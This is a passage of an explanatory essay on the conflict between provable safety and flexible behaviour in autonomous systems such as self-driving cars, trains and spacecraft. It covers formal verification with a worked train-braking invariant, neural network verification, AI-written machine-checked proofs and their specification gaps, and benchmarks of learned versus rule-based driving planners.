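# Predictability versus flexibility in safe autonomous systems

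## The conflict between provable safety and adaptable behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, inspection drone, surgical robot or deep-space probe, that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Its mistakes can injure people or destroy expensive equipment, so its designers want evidence before release that it will stay safe. They also want it to act sensibly when something happens that nobody planned for. These aims conflict because a simple machine is easy to predict, and therefore easier to prove safe, but has few ways of responding to a surprise. Giving it more ways to respond makes it harder to establish what it will never do.

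In an interview with Creighton (2018), *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, André Platzer said that the simplicity that gives the predictability needed for safety "is somewhat at odds with the flexibility" that artificial intelligence needs. Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, builds software for proving autonomous systems safe. He wanted to keep both predictability and flexibility. He thought autonomous systems work best when they run sophisticated software, but that this sophistication is feasible only if engineers keep the system as simple as they can.

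### The parts of an autonomous machine

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines a robot as an automation system with actuators that uses sensing and a software control system to perform tasks in the physical world. In a car, the sensors are cameras, radar and satellite positioning. The controller is the software that turns their measurements into commands, and the actuators (engine, brakes, steering) carry out those commands. Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant, which here is the car itself. As the car moves, the sensors take new measurements and the cycle repeats.

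Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call this cycle the sense-plan-act loop and illustrate it with automated emergency braking. The sensing stage estimates the positions, outlines and motion of nearby cars and cyclists. A decision stage assesses the danger, and if necessary the system overrides the driver and brakes. The system can cause harm by failing to brake or by braking hard when nothing is there.

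*Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 paper by Fulton and Platzer on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software and physical motion interact), describes a common way to divide the controller of a fully self-driving car into levels. A route planner picks the roads, and a behavioural level recognises contexts such as a lane change or an intersection. Below it, a motion planner works out the manoeuvre and low-level control sets the engine and brakes. Many designs use machine learning for perception and parts of the planning, so those parts behave according to their training rather than rules written by a programmer.

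### Testing and formal verification

Testing means running the machine, or a simulation of it, through selected situations and watching for failures. A passed test is evidence only about situations like the one tested. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case allowed by a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets the goal of AI systems that are "provably correct with respect to mathematically-specified requirements".

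Fulton and Platzer give the example of a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. Their equations model the car's position and speed, its acceleration and braking power, the longest delay before the controller can act again, and a bounded disturbance that makes the car accelerate or brake somewhat differently than commanded. The car must always stay short of the obstacle. A proof covers every starting speed and distance from which the car can still brake in time, under every disturbance within the bounds. Test drives can cover only some of these combinations, and Fulton and Platzer judged in 2018 that self-driving cars had become too complex for testing to establish their safety even statistically.

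According to Platzer's slides for *Safe AI for CPS*, a machine with a safety proof can still crash if the proof contains a mistake or the model is not accurate enough.

### What predictability means

A machine is predictable, as the term is used here, when engineers can state limits before it runs that its behaviour will not cross. *PretVM* (2024), a paper on software that must meet deadlines, notes that whether a system is predictable depends on which prediction one wants to make. In that field the usual prediction is a worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a task can take. An engineer then knows that the next run will not exceed the limit, but not exactly how long it will last.

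Predictability is different from determinism, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A system is deterministic when the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same behaviour. The Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee emphasises in *Determinism* (2021) that this is, strictly speaking, a property of models and not of physical systems.

Physicists are familiar with the point that a deterministic system is not necessarily predictable, and *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) faults the philosopher Karl Popper for conflating the two ideas. The point holds for computers too. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) recorded the memory and processor loads of programs on ordinary Intel-based machines and tried to forecast them. Some simple programs were easy to forecast. The compiler gcc, a far more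 complex program, was not, although a computer running it follows fixed rules at every step. Similarly, a trained neural network may give the same output every time for the same image, but nobody can say beforehand what it will output for all the images it might receive.

Fulton and Platzer's car model shows that a controller does not have to be deterministic to be predictably safe. The controller may accelerate or brake when there is enough room, and must brake when there is not. The model does not specify which permitted action the controller will take, so an observer cannot tell whether the car will speed up in the next second. The proof still guarantees that the car will not hit the obstacle, whatever sequence of permitted actions the controller chooses. Platzer's slides list this as a drawback of verification, since a proof establishes "what is safe" but leaves open "what is useful".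 However, this also allows something other than the proof, such as a learning algorithm, to pick the useful action from among the safe ones.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a similar distinction for AI in general, and recommends predicting indicators such as safety or performance where predicting the full behaviour is impractical. It imagines six systems for driving a car, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's performance depends in a simple way on how winding the road is, another's depends on how thick the fog is, and two show no simple pattern. An operator can keep the fog-sensitive car in the garage on foggy days, but has no similar way to avoid failures that follow no pattern. Such predictions are estimates of probability, which are much weaker than a bound that holds in every case.

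### What flexibility means

Flexibility is the ability to act acceptably in unanticipated situations, meaning those the designers neither modelled nor tested. *Autonomous Systems* (Watson and Scheidt, 2005), an overview from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, defines autonomous systems as those that can change their behaviour in response to unanticipated events during operation. (The ISO/IEC standard defines autonomy more narrowly, reserving the word for systems that can modify their own intended domain of use or goal. Most self-driving cars would count under it as merely automated.) Watson and Scheidt ask only that a machine react to anomalies appropriately, "if not optimally". A car that stops short of a flooded road does so even if a bolder driver could have got through.

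Watson and Scheidt's account of spacecraft shows that the conflict is older than modern machine learning. Space engineers traditionally tried to analyse everything that might happen on a mission, designed a response to each event, and kept the whole design simple. This approach worked well while missions were modest. On the New Horizons mission to Pluto, however, a signal would take up to four hours to travel one way, so the craft had to make some high-level decisions without human help. The usual responses to an anomaly could also be wrong during the flyby. More autonomy on board was the obvious remedy, but Watson and Scheidt report that much of the space community's research on autonomy never reached a mission, because of problems with verification and validation.

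### The argument and its hidden assumption

Fulton and Platzer call the discrepancy between formal verification and AI the "most fundamental mismatch" facing anyone who wants guarantees for machines that learn. Formal verification benefits from simplicity, which permits comprehensive predictions about all possible behaviours. People value AI techniques for handling unpredictable situations, but the flexibility that makes this possible also makes the algorithm's exact behaviour harder to predict. In his slides, Platzer describes flexibility and adaptability as "diametrically opposed" to predictability and simplicity.

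1. Safety needs strong predictions about everything the machine might do.
2. Strong predictions need simplicity.
3. Open environments produce unanticipated situations.
4. Acting acceptably in unanticipated situations needs sophistication.
5. So one machine cannot be both fully predictable and fully flexible.

The demand for predictions about everything arises because machines stay in service for a long time. Fulton and Platzer see no safe argument for ignoring a disturbance with a 5 per cent probability, because it may well occur over an extended drive. Traditional safety engineering is just as strict and requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) describes how regulators, by contrast, retreated from absolute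 certainty as software grew more complex and settled for a threshold of acceptable risk that industry can realistically meet. How strong the predictions must be therefore depends on how much residual risk society will accept.

Strong predictions are linked to simplicity partly for a mathematical reason. Fulton and Platzer note that safety is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine, for every possible control program, whether it is safe. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular complicated program is safe, but they must find the proof through a mixture of manual effort and partial automation, and a tangled design makes this harder. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the near-complete understanding of a system found in traditional practice is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. However, the whole machine does not have to be simple, as long as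 the reason it is safe is simple.

Open environments produce surprises. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that happened only because four factors coincided: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Smith gives the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream. A patient may be connected to several pumps while other clinicians give further treatment, and the data that shaped a pump's software may not include that combination.

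The claim that handling surprises requires a sophisticated controller is more open to doubt. A fixed list of responses cannot cover every situation, but that does not mean a complex controller would handle the rest better. Rueß and Burton themselves observe that neural networks are usually not robust on inputs unlike those they have seen. Experiments are needed to establish whether complex controllers handle surprises better.

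Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a single component must be both simple and sophisticated. The premises require simplicity only of the part that guarantees safety and sophistication only of the part that deals with the unexpected. If these can be different parts, the argument no longer shows that a machine can't be both provably safe and adaptable. Platzer's wording allows for this, since he speaks of a safety *side* and an AI *side*.

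His proof software is divided this way. By his account, the correctness of a verdict depended on some 66,000 lines of code in the older version. The newer one, KeYmaera X, is about as large, but only 2,000 lines are critical. The rest of the code can use any method to search for proofs, because the small core rejects every invalid step. A car is a harder case. When the core rejects a step, the prover has no proof yet and nobody is hurt, but a car at speed that rejects a manoeuvre must do something else in time.

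### Is the conflict deeper than engineering?

Some authors think that the incompatibility lies in the nature of knowledge. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, calls certainty and adaptability "conflicting goals" and derives the conflict from Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let S be a statement such as "the car will stay in the lane" and O an observation. The law gives the revised probability as

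P(S | O) = P(O | S) · P(S) / P(O).

If someone is certain of S, P(S) equals 1. P(O | S) then equals P(O), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule and the revised probability is still 1. No observation O can therefore change their belief in S.

The derivation is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lee draws. A person or an algorithm can be certain that the car will stay in its lane and still learn how fast to take the bend. The argument does apply to the model behind a proof. If an engineer treats the assumed braking power as certain, no amount of skidding will count as evidence against it. Lee makes a related point when he says that formal methods can give confidence only in a model, never in a system.

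The philosopher Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, offers a formula. For an AI system M he defines certainty C(M) as 1 minus the highest probability of error on any input. Scope S(M) is the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of the input and output spaces, Kolmogorov complexity being the length of the shortest program that generates a thing. He conjectures that for every sufficiently expressive system

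C(M) · S(M) ≤ k,

where k is a constant that is the same for all systems. Perfect certainty would then be possible only for systems whose scope is no greater than k. Floridi has no proof, and suspects that the relation may turn out to be an empirical regularity.

The formula's measure of scope is flawed. A very short program can list every possible digital photograph of a given size, so the measure counts this enormous space as small. More important for autonomous machines, Floridi's certainty means giving the *correct* answer to every input, and safety requires less. A car that cannot tell a cyclist from a plastic bag may still be safe if it slows down for both. In practice, Floridi recommends dividing the work between a small verified core and the broad but fallible system around it, on the ground that no single module can have both certainty and broad scope.

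### The main answers

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of some 30 specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. It presents a trade-off between rule-based methods, which are often easier to verify, and learned methods, which typically scale better. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) repeats the judgement that safely handling unknown situations during operation is "the ultimate challenge" for systems that adapt themselves. The computer scientist Sifakis argues that neither established approach is sufficient, because the model-based engineering that worked well for aircraft is inadequate for autonomous systems, and AI that steers directly from sensor data lacks strong guarantees.

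Designers have four main ways to handle this conflict. They can restrict operation to stated roads, weather and speeds (the operational design domain), so that fewer surprises arise. They can try to verify the complex part itself. Thomas Henzinger, in an abstract among ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2024), proposes training a neural controller together with a certificate of its correctness that formal methods can check. They can layer a simple, verified part over the complex one, which Lee compares to flight-envelope protection limiting what a human pilot can make an aircraft do. Or they can do without a proof for the whole machine and rely on its measured safety record. Rueß and Burton doubt that restriction and layering will lead to much progress in the field. They think both suit a rather small class of machines with some learned functions added, and that neither properly supports a machine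 that keeps learning in service.

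## How a simple controller is proved safe

Verifying a complex controller and layering a simple one over it both require proofs about controllers. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, including Platzer, 2025) begins with an example small enough to work through by hand. A network's scheduler assigns a train a point on the track that it must not pass.

### The braking rule

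The train is at position x, moves at speed v and must stop at or before position e. At each control cycle the driver, or the software in the driver's place, either speeds up at rate A or brakes at rate B. That choice stands until the next cycle, which comes at most T seconds later. The driver may always brake, but may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left-hand side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for one full cycle and then braked. The train starts at x, and its present speed carries it vT metres in T seconds. The extra speed rises evenly from zero to AT, so it averages AT/2 and adds AT²/2 metres. The train is then moving at v + AT. Braking at rate B from speed u takes u/B seconds at an average speed of u/2, so the train covers u²/(2B) metres. Substituting v + AT for u gives the last term.

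Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can accelerate at A = 1 and brake at B = 2 metres per second squared, and has a control cycle of one second. If it accelerates for one cycle, it covers 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs another 21²/4 = 110.25 metres to stop, for a total of 130.75 metres. The driver may therefore accelerate with 131 metres left but must brake with 130. Accelerating at 130 metres would take the train 75 centimetres past the limit, even if the driver braked from the next cycle onwards. Braking at once from 20 metres per second takes only 100 metres, so the rule requires braking while the train can still stop before the limit.

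### Why one cycle of foresight is enough

The rule looks a single cycle ahead, but a journey has thousands of cycles and the proof has to cover them all. It does so through an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and implies safety. For the train the invariant is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The condition means that if the train braked now, it would stop in time. The proof assumes that the condition holds at the start. The condition implies safety because v²/(2B) is never negative, so x cannot exceed e. The proof must still show that a cycle of either kind preserves the condition.

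Suppose the train brakes. After t seconds its speed is v − Bt and its position is x + vt − Bt²/2. The predicted stopping point is then

x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/(2B) = x + v²/(2B).

Every term containing t cancels. The train moves forward by exactly as much as its braking distance shrinks, so the stopping point doesn't change.

Now suppose it accelerates. After t seconds the predicted stopping point is x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B), which moves forward as t grows. Its furthest value, at t = T, is the left-hand side of the braking rule. The driver was allowed to accelerate only because that value was at most e, so the invariant holds throughout the cycle, and it still holds if the next cycle comes early.

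Each cycle starts and ends with the invariant true, so the train never passes e, however long it runs. This argument covers every possible sequence of driver choices without listing them individually. In one minute of one-second cycles, there are more than 10¹⁸ such sequences.

### The same argument in a form a computer can check

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for claims about machines that combine computation with physical motion, together with rules for proving those claims. In dL the train consists of two short programs, here with "rule" standing for the braking rule:

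Ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?rule ; a := A)

Plant: t := 0 ; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

The controller sets the acceleration a. The sign ∪ means that either branch may run, but the second can run only if the test after the question mark passes. The plant program starts a clock, and then position changes at rate v and speed at rate a. The conditions after the & sign end the motion before the clock passes T or the train starts to roll backwards.

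The safety claim is then a single formula:

Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe.

Init is the starting assumption and Safe is x ≤ e. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Fulton and Platzer also describe angle brackets, which mean "after at least one possible run". An engineer would need those to state that the train can reach a station, because the formula with square brackets is true even if the controller always brakes and the train never goes anywhere.

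KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. The user enters the formula and, when the proof reaches the loop, supplies the invariant. The prover splits the claim into the parts worked through above: the invariant holds at the start, it implies safety, and one cycle preserves it. It can replace the train's differential equations with their solutions, which leaves statements about real numbers, like the cancellation in the braking case. An algorithm can, in principle, settle such statements. For harder systems, users can script their proofs in a language called Bellerophon. The prover's small trusted core checks every step.

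### Why someone has to find the invariant

Safety is undecidable because a controller could run any calculation and let the train accelerate without limit if the calculation finishes. The train is then safe only if the calculation never finishes. A procedure that could judge the safety of every controller could therefore also determine whether any given calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

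Proving a particular controller safe requires a suitable invariant, and the safety requirement itself will usually not serve as one. For example, a train one metre short of e and moving at 20 metres per second satisfies x ≤ e but violates it a twentieth of a second later. The invariant has to be strict enough that every step preserves it, but loose enough to let the train move. Someone who understands trains can find such an invariant by thinking about braking distances.

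Programs can also search for loop invariants. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) lists work that did this by combining theorem proving with AlphaZero, a learning method known for mastering chess and Go.

The search for an invariant can take a lot of computation, however. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) uses barrier functions, which serve as invariants for systems in continuous motion. A barrier function is zero or negative in the safe region, positive outside it, and does not rise while the controller is working. For the braking train, x + v²/(2B) − e is such a function. Adhikary and Dey note that finding one is in general NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast on all large problems. They make their own search manageable by considering only quadratic functions, for systems whose equations they have approximated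 as linear around an operating point.

### What happens as the controller grows

The proof is more complicated in another version of the example, where Feng and colleagues put the train on a track whose slope varies in an unknown way. The slope adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x, and the designers know only that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. The designers could assume the steepest descent everywhere and use v²/(2(B − F)) as the braking distance.

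To do better, the controller keeps an upper bound y on the slope's present effect. A braking train travels at most v²/(2(B − F)) metres, so before it stops the slope's effect cannot rise above y + k·v²/(2(B − F)). The brakes can be relied on for the difference between B and that amount, or between B and F if F is smaller. The invariant becomes

x + v²/(2(B − min(F, y + k·v²/(2(B − F))))) ≤ e.

The formula for one braking distance now includes another. The invariant also has to state that y is an upper bound, and y has to grow as the train moves because the slope ahead may be steeper. The rule for accelerating must account for all of this one cycle ahead, even though the system is still only one train on one track with two commands.

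The arithmetic also becomes harder. The running time of the standard general methods for deciding whether statements about real numbers are true can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so adding a few variables can make a routine calculation infeasible. Still, every symbol in the longer invariant stands for something physical, which is how Feng and colleagues could work out the invariant. A learned controller doesn't have this advantage. Platzer points out that each operator in a logical formula is easy to interpret, while it is nearly impossible to give a clear meaning to an individual weight in a neural network.

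### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a fixed offset and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In either case, the unit is a linear formula. Once we know which case applies to each unit, the whole network is linear, and computers can easily analyze linear formulas. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which makes the full network hard to analyze.

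The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers trained 45 small networks to replace a large table of advice. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. Each unit can be active or inactive, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, a solver that looks for a counterexample while ignoring the link between each unit's input and output, then repairs the units where the link is broken. To limit the number of cases, it considers a unit's two states separately only when that unit keeps needing repair. Reluplex proved, for example, that most of the networks never report the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, at any distance in a stated range.

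Newer tools rule out many cases by calculating bounds. Consider a unit whose sum is 2p − 3q + 1. If p and q can each be anything from 0 to 1, the sum lies between −2 and 3, so the tool may have to examine both cases. If p lies between 0.8 and 1 and q between 0 and 0.2, the sum lies between 2 and 3, so the unit always passes it on. The tool α,β-CROWN calculates these bounds through a whole network on graphics processors, and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. It came first among thirteen tools in the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

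A narrower range of inputs leaves fewer cases to check, so researchers usually test large networks' properties over only a small range. Typically, they try to prove that a network's label for one photograph cannot change when every pixel is allowed to change slightly. Such a proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies.

The networks in the 2026 competition had from about 100 to about 138 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers set by training. These are the sizes of the problems posed, and a tool that ran out of time on a problem scored nothing for it. The problems for the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the entire picture. The vision transformers, a more recent design, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly,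 and the question was whether the label stays the same after a change of at most 1/255 of the brightness scale. Language models, by comparison, had up to a trillion weights when Platzer wrote in 2024.

Questions closer to the train's invariant involved much smaller networks. One set concerned the stability of a 275-parameter network that flies a simulated drone, across a region of states rather than near a single one. Another small network stood in for the drone's physics. A second set, on learned certificates for control systems, used networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

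A result from one of these tools is also less trustworthy than a proof in KeYmaera X. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, they discover the mistake only if another tool finds an input that violates the property. Because of this risk, a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

Proving a simple controller safe can make it easier to prove that a neural network is safe. Suppose a network drives the train. The braking rule is already known to be safe for all time, so an engineer only has to show that the network never commands acceleration when the rule forbids it. That proof involves no loop or differential equation. Platzer lists work that combines neural network verification with hybrid-systems proofs to show that machines controlled by networks are safe. The network still has to be small enough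 for the verification tools to handle.

### When AI writes the proofs

The premise that strong predictions need simplicity depended partly on how much work a proof took, and in 2026 proofs began to take far less work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a complete computer-checked proof of a theorem whose first proof, by Andrew Wiles, ran to 129 pages. The AI model Claude produced it in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a community effort to do the same and expected it to take years.

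The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs that Claude wrote about ordinary software, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The programs came from 123 open-source libraries, and their developers had not designed them with proofs in mind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes.

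The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

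Nobody will read all 180 million lines, or needs to. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is among the best uses of language models because their mistakes do not matter, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. This weakens the premise that a program must be simple to be proved safe. Engineers can now have a proof even when the program is large and untidy and the reason for its safety is too long for any person to follow. The statement "this program does not crash" is still short, and people can understand it without understanding the program.

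The effort of writing that statement falls much less. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 had written together with proofs. They first rebuilt another group's method and ran it on a set of simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the results, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no statement of what the program's output should be. Their proofs covered matters such as whether the program finishes, but not whether it gives the right answer. This result is somewhat unfair to the model, since the worked example in its instructions contained no such statement either.

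Their second test is more telling, because it used a method that requires every program to include a statement of what it is meant to do. Of the programs that passed verification, 11.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 14.8 per cent on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faults in the tests or in the translation between programming languages. A statement that is too weak would also cause such failures. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the formal statement requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification.

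The train's formula can go wrong in the same way. If an engineer writes starting assumptions that contradict each other, no train can satisfy them. The formula is then true of every controller, and the prover will accept it even for one that never brakes.

People who do this work report that the effort has moved to specifying what must be proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes checking a cryptographic method, where most of the human labour went into statements and definitions that needed dozens of rounds of review. The company expects that a person may have to audit a thousand lines of definitions for a whole cryptographic protocol, but it still found reviewing definitions significantly easier than checking every argument by hand. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also identifies specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions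 as the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus write for a firm that sells verification and has an interest in that conclusion, but Succinct reached it as a user of the technology.

Anthropic's software project had advantages that a physical machine lacks. It could derive its requirements automatically from existing tests, and crashing means much the same thing for every program. A car has no comparable ready-made statement of what it must never do. The software also runs on a processor with a published instruction set, so an accurate model of its surroundings was largely available. Even so, OpenNET notes that the model leaves out programs that do several things at once, code loaded while a program runs, and hardware faults.

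In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how the standard version behaves. To test the match in practice, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining differences were known borderline cases. Comparing two interpreters that many times is easy, but to check the train's model against reality, engineers have to measure how hard real trains brake, on wet rails and with worn brakes. If they put too high a value of B into the formula, the proof will still succeed, even though it assumes stronger braking than the trains can achieve.

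## Whether sophisticated controllers cope better with the unforeseen

The braking train is easy to prove safe partly because it faces only one hazard. Roads have many, including some that no designer has thought of. The case for a complex controller depends on such surprises continuing however well engineers prepare, and on complex controllers handling them better than simple ones. The evidence is strong for the first claim but mixed for the second.

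### Why the surprises do not run out

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, give several causes of unpredictability. Designers have little control over the machine's surroundings, new kinds of objects and events keep appearing, and the number of ways old and new can combine grows exponentially. Suppose an engineer describes a road scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as rain, low sun, a closed lane or a police officer in the road. These features form about a million combinations, and a simulator could run them all. Forty features form about a trillion. Real scenes have far more than 40, and many, like the angle of the sun, vary continuously.

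More computing power would not remove all the causes of unforeseen situations. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone may invent a new object after a car is on the road, and that customers may take a machine to places its developers never considered. Attackers look for situations that developers overlooked. Developers also leave out some unlikely events deliberately, to save time and money, and trust that people nearby will help.

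Most unforeseen combinations are harmless, so judging their danger requires knowing how it is spread among them as well as how many there are. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, made this point in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). A heavy tail here means that very rare events together make up a large share of all the surprises.

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 kilometres on average. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up once every 100,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives 10 million kilometres meets each kind about 100 times, and the engineers can fix all ten. Now suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds, each turning up once every 100 million kilometres. The fleet still meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. If the engineers fix every kind the fleet has met,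 they fix about 950 of the 10,000, and the rate of surprises falls by less than a tenth.

Nobody has measured which of these pictures real roads resemble more. But as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept encountering situations that they had "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

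### The four categories of ISO 21448

The automotive standard ISO 21448 deals with cars that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. A camera may work perfectly, for example, while the software mistakes a white truck for bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they can lead to harm and whether the developers know about them. With examples from roadworks, the categories are these:

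| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A marked lane closure that the car handles correctly in tests | A type of closure sign that the car overlooks, as its developers have discovered |
| **Unknown** | An unfamiliar digging machine that the car happens to avoid | An arrangement of cones that the car will drive through, although nobody has found this out |

Developers redesign the car or restrict its use to reduce the known hazards, and they use simulation and test drives to find unknown ones so they can address those too. Nobody can count the hazards still undiscovered, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

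Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how specifically one describes it. In 2020, Harel and colleagues already listed police instructions and "poorly marked temporary diversions" among the things self-driving cars did not handle adequately. Every developer knows that roadworks exist, but may still not know what their car will do when cones close one lane and something else on the road looks dangerous at the same moment.

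### Shrinking the world instead

Developers can avoid some surprises by keeping the machine away from the places where they happen. A shuttle that runs at walking pace along one fenced route never encounters a freeway closure, and engineers can survey the whole route in advance. However, the shuttle is useful only to people travelling that route. Developers make this trade-off between usefulness and predictability when they define the operational design domain.

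Waymo has chosen a large domain. According to its statement for Californian regulators (Waymo, 2026), the domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at all speed limits and in all rain and fog. Waymo rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle.

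A restriction works only if the car or its operator can tell where the domain ends. Maps show freeways and forecasts warn of snow, but a flooded lane may appear within minutes and is not on any map. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo admitted that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps until it had a proper remedy. The cars then stayed away whenever a flood seemed likely, so the company also lost journeys on which no road would have flooded.

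The description of the domain also omits most of what can happen inside it. Waymo's domain includes a freeway on a clear night, whether or not a road crew has closed two of its lanes.

### Learned and rule-based planners compared

Simulators allow the fairest comparisons, because different planners can face the same scene. In nuPlan, a benchmark made from recordings of city driving, each planner steers a simulated car through traffic and is scored out of 100 for making progress without collisions or other faults. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule-based planner that considers 15 paths along its lane, combining five speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each path a few seconds ahead and picks the best. It scored about 92, well ahead of the purely learned planners tested.

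But most nuPlan scenes show ordinary driving. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, altered the recordings to create rarer situations, including construction zones and crash sites. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could get through these safely. The rule-based planner's 15 candidate paths all followed one lane, so it could not get round an obstacle blocking that lane. The learned planners could choose other paths, but they had been trained on ordinary driving and often chose badly. The best results came from combining a language model, which decided what to do, such as changing lanes, with a rule-based planner, which worked out the movement.

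Since then, developers have built driving models that reason in words before they act. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces a planned path along with a short explanation of what matters in the scene and why. In Nvidia's tests, it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on difficult cases than a model that produced only the path, and it had fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. Both models were learned, so the experiment shows that reasoning helps a learned driver, but not that learned drivers beat rule-based ones. Nvidia itself pairs the model with a second, conventional driving system.

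In 2025, Waymo released a test made up entirely of rare situations. Its 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in all, show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. People rated several possible paths for each critical moment, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, won that year's competition with a score of 7.99 out of 10. On a separate set of scenes, an earlier version of Poutine scored almost as well as the path the recorded car had taken.

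That is impressive for situations so rare, but the test is easier than driving. The model proposes a path for one moment and is not tested on what happens next, whereas a real car that swings slightly too wide must then recover from its new position. Poutine had also trained on other scenes from Waymo's collection, so its training data included this type of problem even though such scenes are rare on the road.

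These experiments support a limited version of the premise. Some rare situations call for a manoeuvre that a simple planner does not have, and a sophisticated planner at least has a chance of handling them. The experiments do not show that it will choose the right manoeuvre in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Waymo on the freeways

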